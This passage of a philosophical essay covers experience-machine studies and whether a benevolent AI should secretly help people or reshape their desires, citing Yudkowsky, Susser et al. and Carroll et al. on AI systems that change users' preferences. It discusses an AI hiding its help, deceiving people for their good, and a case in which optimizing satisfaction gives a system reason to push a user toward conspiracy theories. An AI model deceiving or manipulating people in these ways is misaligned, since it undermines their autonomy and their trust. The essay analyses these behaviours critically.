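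In *The Reversal Test*, the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord (2006) devised a check for this bias. They were writing about human enhancement, but the method applies to any quantity that could go up or down. LessWrong's *Reversal test* uses the human lifespan as an example. Someone who thinks longer lives would be bad can be asked whether shorter lives would be good. If they say no, they must think the present lifespan is about right, and should be able to say why. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often give a good reason.

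Weijers treats the reversed machine as a case of this test, but the EA Forum's *Reversal test* distinguishes the test from the related method of describing a proposed change as if it were already the status quo, which is what De Brigard did. A stricter use of the test could be to ask people who refuse the machine, and so don't want more pleasant illusion in their lives, whether they would like less. Many would probably say yes, for instance because they would want to know if their friends' praise was insincere. Their refusal of the machine would then be consistent, and status quo bias would not be needed to explain it. People who would rather not know about their friends would still need to explain why they refuse the machine.

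De Brigard's reversal removed a bias against the machine but may have introduced a bias toward it, since the machine was now the familiar option. Weijers tried to avoid both biases in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013). He gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios each. Of the 79 who read Nozick's original, 16% said they would plug in. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused gave a reason that the scenario rules out, such as a fear that the machine would break down.

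Another group of students read about a stranger named Boris, who has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for good, and he will not remember choosing. The students had to say what was best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else. Of about eighty students, 54.5% chose the machine. In a sample this small, that is hard to distinguish from an even split, and Weijers concluded that the scenario gives no strong evidence for or against theories such as hedonism.

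*Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) later broke down the difference between the Nozick and Boris results. Removing irrelevant details from the original raised support for the machine by about 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger added 12 points, as did splitting the stranger's past between machine and reality. Status quo bias therefore seems to matter, but the largest single change came from clearer wording.

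Rowland (2017) pointed out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that people who choose the machine for Boris need not be hedonists. They may think reality is good for him but a large gain in pleasure is worth more. De Brigard's results fit this explanation well, because far more students left the machine for a pleasant life in Monaco than for an unpleasant one in prison.

To test whether people give reality any weight, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Of 81 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, 73 said he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven had apparently ticked the wrong box or thought life there would be safer or more pleasant.

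Rowland didn't give participants the option of answering that it makes no difference, which is what a hedonist would say. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards this omission as a serious mistake. Rowland replies that participants also explained their choices, and only one of the 73 said they would have chosen that option. Most wrote that reality matters in itself.

Weijers and Nicholls raise a harder objection, which they call the freebie problem. If two lives are equally pleasant and only one includes contact with reality, even someone who is almost certain that hedonism is true should choose the real one, just in case reality matters. The choice therefore doesn't show how much people value reality, because they give up no pleasure to get it. Weijers and Nicholls suggest asking people to rate a very happy life in the machine and a slightly happy life in reality from one to ten,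 which would allow for ties.

The freebie problem limits what Rowland's figure can show, but it does not account for the written answers. People who chose reality only as a precaution would not usually say that it matters in itself. Most of Rowland's participants probably placed some value on reality itself, though the experiment cannot show how much pleasure they would give up for it.

Other people make a large difference to these choices. In his 2018 survey, Weijers offered 140 American adults a permanent place in a machine that would spare them illness and disability, but where they would meet only improved imitations of people. He told them to ignore the effects on others, and 42% thought they should accept. A separate group of 101 read that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be out of contact whatever they decided, and 68% of them thought they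 should accept.

Most of these people seem to have valued reality much less without the people they loved. A hedonist can explain this by saying that life without them would be lonely and therefore unpleasant. Someone who values real relationships can explain it equally well, because staying in reality would no longer preserve those relationships. The result suggests that some of De Brigard's students stayed in the machine out of attachment to the people they knew there, which is not obviously irrational.

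In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) tested whether people object to artificial happiness or to leaving the real world. They compared the experience machine with two pills, one that produces pleasurable experiences and one that improves overall functioning. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% of participants accepted the machine and 53% accepted the experience pill.

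People who take the experience pill still see the world as it is and can act in it, although their feelings may no longer fit what is happening around them. The pill is therefore a poor test of how much people value reality, but a better guide to how they might react to Pearce's proposal. The functioning pill is different again, because someone could want to function better without caring especially about pleasure.

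Löhr (2019), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found evidence that philosophers' training does not protect them from the mistakes students make. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers in the study were only slightly more consistent across different versions of the machine than other people were. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers misread or resisted some part of the scenario, compared with 39% of the others. One philosopher refused to plug in because of a husband and son, although the question was only about what would be good for the person choosing. These findings weaken the old argument that relies on philosophers' near-unanimous rejection of the machine, but they do not show that the philosophers were wrong.

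These studies all ask about one person at a time. In a 2021 study at a Chinese university, Inglis instead asked about a future in which every sentient being is connected to a machine that provides a constant, heroin-like high with no virtual world. Only 5.3% of participants thought this was a good future that people should want to bring about. This question is closer to the decision that the designers of a powerful AI might face, but it is a weaker test of hedonism. Participants may have considered morality as well as well-being, and some may have pictured the high as boring or disgusting.

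### Life outside the tank

In *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), De Brigard still attributes the reluctance to plug in partly to status quo bias, and adds that people already find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life. But people in Second Life meet one another and decide what to do. In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp likewise argues that people in a shared virtual world could make real friends, and that climbing a virtual Kilimanjaro could take as much planning and skill as climbing the real one. He concludes that the machine has been a distraction, and that philosophers should ask what besides pleasure is good for people, whether their world is real or virtual. Nozick thought a tank in which everyone shared the same illusion would be less objectionable than a private one, but still objectionable.

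A real world managed by an AI is even further from the tank. Joan actually opens the boxes and reads the letters. She has become patient and knowledgeable, so she certainly has a character, and her friends are real people who have their own feelings about her. Two of Nozick's reasons for refusing the machine therefore have little force against most of her life. They apply mainly to the newsletter and its invented admirers. The usual choice between the machine and reality leaves out lives like hers, which are only partly false.

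In an early version of Weijers's survey, 124 students read that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, and 60% chose the machine for the stranger. In the later version, respondents read that people in the machine only felt as if they made autonomous decisions, and 54.5% chose it. The drop is a slight hint that people care about really choosing, but it is too small to rule out chance.

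Nozick described two other machines that are more like a managing AI. A transformation machine turns its users into the sort of person they want to be. A result machine brings about in the real world whatever its users would have brought about themselves. Neither has to deceive anyone, but Nozick still found them disturbing because of "their living of our lives for us". Joan does her own cataloguing, so this objection doesn't apply to her mornings in the archive, but it is stronger against the years in which an AI decided which of her efforts would win praise.

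## If an AI hides its help, do people still steer their own lives?

Unlike Nozick's result machine, which leaves its users with nothing to do, an AI that hid its help could leave people as busy as they are now. They would study, look for work and start businesses, while the AI secretly made things turn out well. In *Free to Optimize*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) asked whether they would still be steering their own lives. Yudkowsky is an American AI researcher and writer best known for warning that advanced AI could destroy humanity, but in this essay he assumes the AI is benevolent.

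### Two dangers of strong help

For Yudkowsky, people steer their lives when they can push their own future toward what they want and partly understand how their actions lead to results. Help from other people rarely threatens this, because friends and parents cannot predict the future and miss most of the ways a person's actions could affect that person's life. They therefore leave the person plenty to do, whereas an AI with a much better understanding might leave the person nothing to do.

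Yudkowsky warns that help can be so strong that a person's choices no longer affect how things turn out, or seem so reliable that people stop trying. His example of the second danger is a child with a hundred million dollars in a trust fund, who could still do many things but has little reason to. He admits that some such children turn out well, and he offers the example as a common observation, without data.

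Hiding the help is meant to address the second danger, because people won't relax if they don't know that anyone will rescue them. Yudkowsky considers an AI that pretends it won't help and then helps anyway. He remarks that this trick did not work well for Alan Greenspan and Ben Bernanke, two former chairs of the US central bank, presumably because investors came to expect a rescue whatever officials said. He thinks a superintelligence might deceive people better.

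Even if the AI hid its help perfectly, the first danger would remain. A child in the back seat of a car can be absorbed in turning a toy steering wheel, but hiding the fact that it is a toy doesn't let the child steer the car. Similarly, people who work hard because they think the result depends on them are mistaken if it doesn't.

Yudkowsky argues that this mistake can matter even if people feel exactly as they would if they were in control, because they can care about the world as well as their own states of mind. They may want to actually steer their lives, just as they may want a lover who is conscious rather than a puppet that only seems to be. If people do not want an AI to fool them, he argues, its designers should make it respect that wish. A hedonist will deny that this wish matters in itself. The argument also gives an AI no reason to be open with people who wouldn't mind being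 fooled.

### A million dollars, given two ways

Yudkowsky uses a money example to show how the link between choices and results can be cut. An AI wants you to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts you will earn $999,750 on your own, so it gives you $250 and leaves. You could say you earned 99.975% of the money and the AI hardly helped. You could also say your work made no difference, because if you had done nothing, the AI would have foreseen that and given you the whole million.

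If you earn *e* dollars, this top-up AI leaves you with max(1,000,000, *e*), the larger of the two amounts. If another AI gave everyone $1,000,000, whatever they were going to do, and then left, you would end up with 1,000,000 + *e*.

| You earn | Top-up | Total with the top-up | Total with the flat gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
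| $999,750 | $250 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |
| $1,200,000 | $0 | $1,200,000 | $2,200,000 |

The top-up AI gives you a dollar less for each dollar you earn below a million, which has the same effect as a 100% tax, whereas with the flat gift each dollar you earn makes you a dollar richer. If you earn $999,750, the flat gift is 4,000 times as large as the top-up and makes up slightly more than half of your total. Yudkowsky still concludes that the AI that gave more "constrained your destiny less", because your total depended on what you did.

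The flat gift is more likely than a secret top-up to make people stop trying. Someone who already has a million dollars may not bother to earn another, like the child with the trust fund. The top-up could keep people working harder while giving them less control.

The top-up AI, however, gives you the $250 before you start work. Once the AI has gone, you really would have only $250 if you did nothing. If you treat the gift as fixed, your total is 250 + *e*, and every dollar you earn adds to it. Yudkowsky holds that the gift would have changed with your decision, because the AI based it on a forecast of that decision. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put a million dollars in a closed box only if it expects you to take that box and leave a second one containing a thousand dollars. People who take only the closed box reason as Yudkowsky does, treating the prediction as depending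 on their choice.

Philosophers still disagree about Newcomb's problem, but the case against the top-up doesn't depend on solving it. An AI that waited until the end of the year and then made up any shortfall would be responding to what people had actually earned. A hidden helper that watched them all their lives could work the same way, and their efforts would then make no difference to the total in the most ordinary sense.

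Yudkowsky raises a harder objection himself. Suppose an AI gives you a flat million because it has forecast your earnings and wants you to end up with exactly $1,999,750. The gift, your work and your total are the same as before. But on his view you now have less control, because the AI would have given you more if it had forecast that you would earn less. The value of the help then seems to depend on how the AI chose the amount, which is a strange thing to care about and makes it hard for any AI to help.

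Yudkowsky answers that people care how some results come about but not others. He would not mind who cured cancer or how. He sees making a life for oneself as different, because doing it oneself is much of the point, and an AI that wants to help people has to respect that even if it finds the preference awkward. He adds that an AI's reasoning affects its behavior. For example, an AI that was not aiming for a million dollars would be very unlikely to give anyone exactly $250.

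A reader of the essay suggested a simpler answer, that people care about what the AI would have done if they had worked harder or less hard. This makes the preference look much less strange. If a teacher gives every essay a mark of 70, a student has no control over her mark, even if she wrote a good essay that deserves 70. Likewise, someone with a secret top-up did the work and may have done it well, but the work did not determine how much money they ended up with.

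The example also shows that a guarantee need not take away much control. The top-up makes effort pointless only for people who would earn less than the guaranteed amount. A guarantee of $1,000,000 would affect nearly everyone, but a guarantee of $10,000 would not affect most people.

### The case for hiding

Plato defended well-meant deception more than two thousand years ago. In his *Republic* (EdTech Books, *republic 3*), Socrates says rulers may lie for the public good, as doctors may prescribe medicine, but ordinary people should do neither. He then proposes a founding myth, which scholars call the noble lie. Citizens will hear that their childhood was a dream and that the earth formed and bore them, so they should defend their country like a mother and treat one another as brothers. They will also hear that God mixed gold into those fit to rule, silver into their helpers, and brass and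 iron into farmers and craftsmen.

Socrates hopes that people who believe this lie will care more for the city and for one another. According to *The Noble Lie* (2025), a teaching text, he trusts only the rulers of his ideal city with such a lie, because they are philosophers who love the truth and will lie for good ends. An AI that understood people far better than any ruler, and wanted nothing for itself, might seem to deserve even more trust.

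The comparison with medicine is weaker than it looks, because patients usually know that they are taking something and can tell their doctor if it makes them worse, but Plato's citizens can do neither. Socrates would even like the rulers to believe the myth, which would leave nobody able to notice if it stopped doing good. Shortly before he proposes it, he gets his companion to agree that losing the truth is an evil and that people lose it against their will. So the lie does some harm even by his own account, and its benefits have to be large enough to justify that harm.

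The British philosopher John Hick made a more sympathetic argument for hiding, though he was writing about God. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Hick (1922—2012)*, he thought that God keeps people at an "epistemic distance", so that God's existence is not obvious from the world. People are free to live as if nature is all there is, or to come to see God in it. Hick thought that beings who lived face to face with unlimited power and goodness could hardly consider turning away. He also thought people are more like children, who need surroundings in which they can grow up, than like pets, whose owners try to make their lives as pleasant as possible.

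Peped's *Evaluating Hick's idea of Epistemic Distance* quotes a related argument that if God had made people able only to love Him, there would be something "inauthentic" about their love.

A superintelligence that everyone knew about might overwhelm people in a similar way. They might consult it before every decision, behave well to impress it, or stop forming their own opinions because it could easily correct them. If it stayed hidden, they could argue, experiment and make up their own minds without always wondering what it thought.

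But Hick's God lets people struggle, because Hick thought goodness is more valuable when people develop it slowly through their own efforts. An AI that stayed hidden and kept rescuing people would give them the distance without the struggle. Hick's argument therefore supports an AI that hides and mostly does nothing, rather than one that secretly helps. Tegmark's protector god falls between the two because it allows some preventable suffering, though it does so to stay hidden and not to help anyone grow.

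It is also doubtful that freedom requires this kind of distance. Trakakis (2007) argues in *An epistemically distant God?* that Hick was concerned with people's freedom to enter a personal relationship with God, and that God would not have to hide to preserve that freedom. Children know their parents exist and still defy them. But parents are much less impressive than a superintelligence, so some of Hick's worry remains.

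### The case against hiding

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. The paper is about companies that use personal data to steer customers, workers and voters, but its definition also covers manipulators with good intentions.

They contrast manipulation with persuasion and coercion by describing a car dealer who wants her sales staff to work late. She can persuade them by offering overtime pay or pointing out that they would earn more commission, or coerce them by threatening to fire them. In either case they know what she is doing and can take it into account, even if coercion leaves them no acceptable choice. If she is only pretending to have the authority to fire them, she is manipulating them, because they misunderstand how she is influencing them.

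Their martini example is closer to the case of a helpful AI. You love martinis and plan to spend the evening drinking, though you agree that you shouldn't. Your friends know you worry about your weight, so they secretly arrange to post articles about how fattening alcohol is. You see the articles and stay sober, which is a better decision by your own standards. Susser and colleagues still say your friends manipulated you, because they interfered in your decision without your knowledge. If other friends had openly paraded martinis in front of you until you gave in, the decision would have been your own, though a worse one.

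Some hidden help does not fit this definition. When the AI spotted Joan's heart condition, it improved her health without necessarily influencing any of her decisions. A secret top-up does fit, because the AI hides it to influence how hard people work. They might work less if they knew about it.

Susser and colleagues argue that hidden help can take something from people even if they would have made the same decision anyway, because people want to make up their own minds as well as get good results. They quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose his own furniture and write his own lectures, even though a decorator or a talented graduate student might do it better. Scanlon feels this more strongly about decisions such as his choice of career. The example shows that many people value choosing for themselves, but it doesn't show how much they would give up for it.

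Susser and colleagues accept that manipulation is sometimes justified, for instance to free a kidnap victim, but they hold that it always does some harm, which must be weighed against the benefits. A defender of hidden help can agree and argue that an AI's benefits would be enormous.

Other philosophers reject the definition of manipulation as hidden influence. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, argues that manipulation is sometimes open and proposes defining it as careless influence. If he is right, an AI could manipulate people even if it told them what it was doing. That would be a reason to expect more of an AI that helps openly, but it wouldn't excuse one that hides its help.

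When an AI hides its help, people also can't consent or object to it. They might agree to it in advance, as volunteers in a drug trial agree not to know whether they are taking the drug. But then they would know that help was probably coming, and they might stop trying. To keep them trying, the AI would have to make them forget that they had agreed, so they still wouldn't know they were living with hidden help.

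An AI could give people a reason to keep trying without deceiving them if it helped only some of the time. Suppose the top-up AI announces that it will toss a coin for each person who earns less than a million dollars, and make up the shortfall only if the coin lands heads. Someone who earns *e* dollars will end up with 500,000 + *e*/2 on average. Each extra dollar they earn raises that average by 50 cents, so they still have a reason to work. But half the people who fall short will get nothing from an AI that could easily have helped them.

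People can also be harmed by discovering the hidden help. Nobody can examine everything that influences them, so people assume, among other things, that no one is secretly arranging their lives, as a television producer does in the film *The Truman Show*. According to Susser and colleagues, people who learn that someone has manipulated them feel like puppets, because a decision that had seemed their own turns out to have served someone else's reasons. The discovery can also make people doubt things that were real. If Joan learned about the invented letters, she might stop believing the few that came from actual readers, and she would have no reason to trust the AI when it told her which ones were real.

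The weight this harm deserves depends on how likely people are to discover the AI's help. A very capable AI might keep its help secret for a long time, but it would have to keep it from everyone. If the chance of discovery were one in a thousand each year, it would be nearly 10% over a century, and a single leak could reach the whole population.

People are upset to learn that someone has deceived them because they think the deception was already bad for them. If it had not harmed them before they found out, they should wish they had never found out. Some people probably would wish that, but others would rather know.

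### Open help and stable rules

An AI could avoid deceiving anyone by helping openly but sparingly. It might answer when asked and otherwise step in only in emergencies. Stuart Russell, another AI researcher, compares this restraint to that of a parent who stops tying a child's shoelaces. In the money example, helping this way would mean a low guarantee, such as $10,000, that everyone knew about. People could then object to the guarantee or argue for a different amount, which they can't do if they don't know it exists.

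Yudkowsky doubts that this would be enough. In *Amputation of Destiny* (2008), he discusses Banks's Culture novels, in which everyone knows that machines called Minds run society. He thinks the Minds' presence is a problem in itself, because it stops human beings from being the main characters in their own story, whereas many readers object only to the Minds' occasional meddling. He makes the same complaint about the lion Aslan in *The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe*, who could have defeated the White Witch without the four children. He asks readers whether they wouldn't prefer to have the same health, wealth and freedom without any Minds nearby.

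Perhaps many would, but they might not be able to have the Culture without its Minds. One reader replied that the Culture needs them to protect it from people who would seize power by force.

In *31 Laws of Fun* (2009), Yudkowsky adds that offering people a way around a challenge makes the challenge feel less real, even if they never take it. This may be true of some challenges, but he gives no evidence, and marathon runners still seem to find the race a real challenge even though they could travel the same distance by bus.

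Yudkowsky prefers that an AI help by improving the rules by which the world works and then leave people alone. He points out that people pray to gods because they hope for special treatment, but nobody prays to gravity to spare their airplane. People learn how gravity works and design the airplane accordingly. He finds a similar idea in law, where judges follow earlier decisions partly so that people can predict what a court will do and make plans. *31 Laws of Fun* specifies that the rules should be the same for everyone, and that a good initial choice of rules should replace intervention in individual lives.

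The flat gift of a million dollars is a simple rule of this kind. In Joan's town, an AI might make sure every home was dry and everyone had regular heart checks, but it would not write to her newsletter. People can only use rules they know about, so nobody has to lie. Yudkowsky presents this as a minimum standard for any other form of help.

One reader worried that better rules would be so complicated that people would need the AI to interpret them, and so would in effect live under an alien mind. Yudkowsky replied that judges' reasoning is complicated too, but people can predict it because judges think in similar ways to them. His test was whether rules are predictable to the people who live under them. He conceded that modern law fails this test, since no one can know all the regulations, and suggested that a person should be able to read the entire law in a month.

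The objection about the AI's reasoning also applies here. An AI that could forecast how every life would go under every possible set of rules could choose the set that gave Joan exactly the life it wanted for her. The rules would be public and stable, but she would have no more control than she has with the top-up. To avoid this, the AI would have to choose rules without aiming at particular results for particular people. Giving everyone the same rules makes it much harder to tailor them to one person, because a rule that suited the AI's plans for Joan would upset its plans for her neighbors. People would also need some assurance that the AI would not change the rules whenever it liked, or it would still dominate them.

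Stable rules would sometimes be hard on people, because the AI could not make exceptions. Yudkowsky wants the rules to limit how bad things can get. In the world he imagines, touching a hot stove would still cause a painful blister, but a moment's inattention could not leave someone in a wheelchair for life. It is harder to write a rule for Joan's unhappy attempt to become a composer. An AI that followed his proposal might have offered everyone free lessons, but it would not have arranged for her to succeed or steered her toward the archive. She might eventually have become a composer, or failed for many more years.

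## Is it good to get what you want if an AI shaped the want?

In Yudkowsky's examples, people want the same things whether or not an AI helps them, but Joan's AI replaced her ambition to compose with a love of the archive. A simple desire-satisfaction theory implies that this made her better off, because she now wants something she can have.

### The fox and the grapes

The philosopher Jon Elster began the modern discussion of such cases with an old fable. A fox can't reach some grapes, so he tells himself they are sour and stops wanting them. Elster (1982), in *Sour grapes*, used the story to criticize utilitarians, who judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that measure, the fox loses nothing by being kept from the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he couldn't have them, so his indifference is a poor reason for keeping them from him.

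Elster thought that deliberately giving up a hopeless want could be good for a person's autonomy. Someone who will never play professional football, for example, can choose to build a life around other things. Elster called this character planning. Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that Elster never found a clear line between character planning and sour grapes. Conscious planning can't distinguish the two, because most harmless wants, such as hunger, arise without it. Bovens (1992) proposed in *Sour grapes and character planning* that character planning, unlike sour grapes, leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences. A skilful AI could pass that test by adjusting a person's other preferences to match the new one.

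People who study poverty have described more serious cases. The economist Amartya Sen cited a 1944 survey near Calcutta, taken the year after a famine, in which 45.6% of widowers rated their health as ill or indifferent. Only 2.5% of widows did, although widows as a group were especially short of food and care. The survey asked about health, not wants, so it is better evidence that people's reports about their lives adapt than that their desires do.

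Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but her idea of what she could ask for had shrunk, and she saw the abuse as part of women's lot. She eventually left, came to hold firm views about her bodily integrity, and now helps other battered women go to the police.

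The philosopher Serene Khader warns against treating such women as dupes. According to a review of her book *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment*, she thinks they often choose reasonably among bad options. She sees their preferences as a problem because they don't lead to flourishing lives, not because the women lack autonomy. On Khader's approach, there is probably less wrong with Joan's love of the archive than on Elster's, because Joan's life is fairly rich. But her approach needs an account of flourishing, which desire theorists hoped to do without.

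If only satisfaction matters, changing people's wants to match what they have is as good as getting them what they already want, and it may be much easier. Heathwood, who defends a desire theory, acknowledges that critics regard defective desires as a decisive objection to theories like his. Desire theorists can reply that satisfying a bad want is good in itself, and that any harm comes from the other wants it frustrates later. That is a fair answer for a craving that ruins someone's health, but a weaker one when an AI makes sure the new want doesn't frustrate any others.

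In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit (1984) imagined someone who injects you with an addictive drug and guarantees you a lifetime's supply. You wake each morning with a very strong desire for another injection, and you satisfy it at once. Neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. If satisfying more desires makes a life go better, and strong desires count for more, this person has done you a great favor, which is hard to believe. Parfit therefore preferred to count only global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. You would rather not become an addict, and once you were one you would wish you weren't, so on this view the addiction is bad for you.

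Parfit's answer relies on the addict's regret. An AI that could create a craving might also create a global preference for a life with the craving in it. Parfit did consider a minor case in which you would be glad of either choice. You would be mildly glad if you had gone to a party, but very glad if you had stayed at home with *King Lear*. He thought *King Lear* would give you the better evening because you would prefer it more strongly. That rule is sensible for choosing an evening, but an AI that followed it would aim for whichever life it could make people approve of most strongly.

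### Whose want is it?

Another response is to count only the wants that are a person's own. Harry Frankfurt's test, which Joan passes, is one way to identify them. Gerald Dworkin similarly held that autonomy is the capacity to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher values. Colburn describes a counterexample from Marilyn Friedman, in which a woman raised to be obedient hates washing the dishes and wishes she didn't hate it. On Dworkin's view, suppressing the hatred would make her more autonomous, yet the hatred may be the most independent thing about her.

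An AI could produce the same result deliberately. Joan's AI has influenced much of what she relies on when she reflects, including her memories, her friends' opinions and her sense of what she is good at.

Colburn adds a condition about covert influence, meaning influence that would no longer explain a want if the person knew about it. In an example he borrows from Roger Crisp, a cinema flashes single-frame adverts for ice cream during a film, and people in the audience come to want some, supposedly because it is delicious. If they learned about the adverts, they would either find other reasons for wanting ice cream or start to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. Similarly, the fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he realises he thinks so only because they are out of reach.

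Joan's case is mixed. The praise the AI arranged for her history work would probably have had little effect if she had known where it came from, so that influence was covert. Some of the friends who interested her in the archive might have done so even if she had known why she met them. Colburn treats the absence of covert influence as necessary for independence and leaves open whether it is sufficient. It seems insufficient, because an AI could tell someone it was about to rewire their tastes and then do so, and the resulting tastes would still not seem independent.

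John Christman and Alfred Mele consider how a person came to have a want. Christman asks whether the person would have resisted the process that produced it if they had paid attention to that process and could reflect on it without impairment. Mele imagines two academics. Ann works very hard because of values she developed over many years. Beth is more easygoing until her dean hires brainwashers, who give her values like Ann's overnight. Beth now approves of her values as fully as Ann approves of her own, but they don't seem to be hers, because the brainwashing bypassed her control over her own mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Mele also holds that autonomous people must be able to reflect critically on their desires and change them as a result.

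Over the ten years in which Joan changed, she used her own judgement: she listened to praise and criticism, met people, and drew reasonable conclusions. The AI controlled the evidence but didn't obviously bypass her judgement. Christman's question also has no single answer, because Joan would have fought the process at forty-eight but might be grateful for it at fifty-eight. An AI could even make her weary of music first, so that she wouldn't resist the next step. A historical test can deal with this only if it covers the whole sequence and treats control over a person's evidence as a way of bypassing their judgement.

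The origin of a want may matter less if the person can still revise it. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* points out that autonomy can't require people to create their values from nothing, or nobody would be autonomous. It need only require that they can assess their values critically. Joan can do that, but if the AI filters out every concert and old friend that might revive her interest in music, she will never have a reason to. She can't discover this filtering by examining herself, but the AI's designers could by checking what it keeps from her. That makes whether she can still revise the want the most practical of the tests.

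### A man who liked making things

Suppose a furniture maker named Marek rates a day of making things at 8 out of 10 and a day of the pastimes an AI could supply at 4. The AI could support his work and leave his tastes alone, or it could gradually change his tastes until he rates making things at 2 and the pastimes at 10, and then supply the pastimes. Which option is better for him depends on which tastes count, because making things rates higher by his original tastes (8 against 4) and the pastimes rate higher by his changed ones (10 against 2).

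| | By his old wants | By the new wants | By the wants he has at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support the making | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| Change his tastes and supply pastimes | 4 | 10 | 10 |

The workshop scores 4 points higher by Marek's old wants, and the pastimes score 8 points higher by his new ones. The last column judges each day by the wants he has on that day. This lets the AI set the standard by changing his wants, though it may look like a fair compromise.

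According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew thinks that when people's values will change, a rational choice should follow a weighted combination of their past, present and expected future values. Suppose Marek gives his present wants a weight of *w* and his future wants the remaining 1 − *w*. If he keeps his tastes, he rates the workshop at 8 now and later, so supporting it scores 8. Changing his tastes rates 4 by his present wants and 10 by his future ones, so it scores 4*w* + 10(1 − *w*), or 10 − 6*w*. Supporting the workshop scores higher if *w* is more than one third.

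That calculation leaves out the new wants if Marek never acquires them. If they count anyway, supporting the workshop scores only 8*w* + 2(1 − *w*), or 2 + 6*w*. It is then the higher-scoring option only if his present wants get more than two thirds of the weight.

Weighing past and future selves in this way suits many ordinary decisions. People considering having a child, for example, may reasonably give some weight to what they will care about as parents. The method is riskier when an AI chooses, because the AI can raise the scores by making future wants stronger. If it could make Marek want the pastimes ten times as intensely, for a score of 100, his present wants would need about 96% of the weight for even the first calculation to favor keeping the workshop.

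*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, an essay on an online forum, gives a reason to favor the old wants. It adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Arneson, who imagined a pill that would remove his love for his spouse, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. In the essay's version, he would instead spend his days happily reading about science and be more satisfied over his lifetime. The essay argues that refusing the pill differs from ordinary short-sightedness, such as spending all one's savings, because Arneson would be neglecting wants he will never have rather than wants he will have in old age.

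The essay concludes that there is reason to satisfy the wants people have, but no reason to create new wants just to satisfy them. On this view, the AI should support Marek's workshop. A drawback of the view is that it implies teaching a child to love music is valuable only for the other wants it serves. The essay also accepts that its view would probably make preventing human extinction a lower priority, since missing out on the satisfaction of future people would not count as a loss.

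The principle also stops protecting Marek once the AI has changed his wants. His new wants would be real and count like any others, so the principle that forbade the change would then require the AI to supply the pastimes.

Arneson suggested that the two sets of desires might not be comparable. If so, he wrote, we should be neither glad nor sad for the sake of a friend who swallowed such a pill by accident. Many people would find that hard to accept if the friend had just stopped loving his family.

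### Why a satisfied user can be an easier target

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that the goal of satisfying Marek can be enough to give an AI a reason to change his tastes. The paper starts from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an AI that learns by trial and error. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Its goal is to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that makes the total reward as large as possible. The model normally assumes that one fixed function sets the rewards.

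Carroll and colleagues add a variable, θ, for everything about a person that affects how they evaluate things, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each value of θ has its own reward function, so the same event can get different scores depending on which version of the person evaluates it. An action can change both the world and θ, so the model gives the joint probability of the next state and the next θ, given the current ones and the action. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no policy is best by the standards of every version of the person that could arise. Marek's situation is ambiguous in this sense.

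In one of the paper's examples, a system can show a man named Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him believe them. Bob rates the first exposure at −100 but, once he believes, rates each further exposure at +100. If the system adds up his ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two steps and positive after three. Its best policy is therefore to convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

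The paper also proves a more general result for a person who has two possible reward functions and can't return to the first after leaving it. If the person's average reward could be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then over a long enough period every optimal policy makes the change. A one-off loss of reward only lengthens the period needed. Suppose Marek lost 60 points of satisfaction when the AI changed his tastes. If the new tastes brought him 2 extra points a day, they would make up the loss in 30 days.

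The system can manipulate people without intending to, if it learns that some actions lead to higher scores later. Making it plan less far ahead would remove some of these incentives but not all. For example, a system that looks only one step ahead has an incentive to offer clickbait, because the trust it will lose later doesn't affect its choice.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight goals that designers might give an AI whose users' preferences can change. The last column of the table below applies each goal to Marek, assuming that without the AI he would keep his old tastes and split his days equally between making things and similar pastimes.

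| Goal | Main weakness | Choice for Marek |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward: judge each moment by the wants the person has then | Encourages the AI to create wants that are easy to satisfy | Change his tastes |
| Final reward: judge everything by the wants the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection | Change his tastes |
| Initial reward: judge everything by the wants the person starts with | Tends to lock people into those wants | Support the making |
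| Natural shifts: judge by the wants the person would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping people develop better wants | Support the making |
| Constrained real-time reward: satisfy current wants, but let them develop only as they would without the AI | Rules out good influence too, and may leave the AI little to do | Support the making |
| Myopic reward: consider only the next moment | Limits what the AI can do, and still allows clickbait | Support the making, unless changing him pays off at once |
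| Privileged reward: judge by one chosen set of wants | Someone has to choose the set | Depends on the set |
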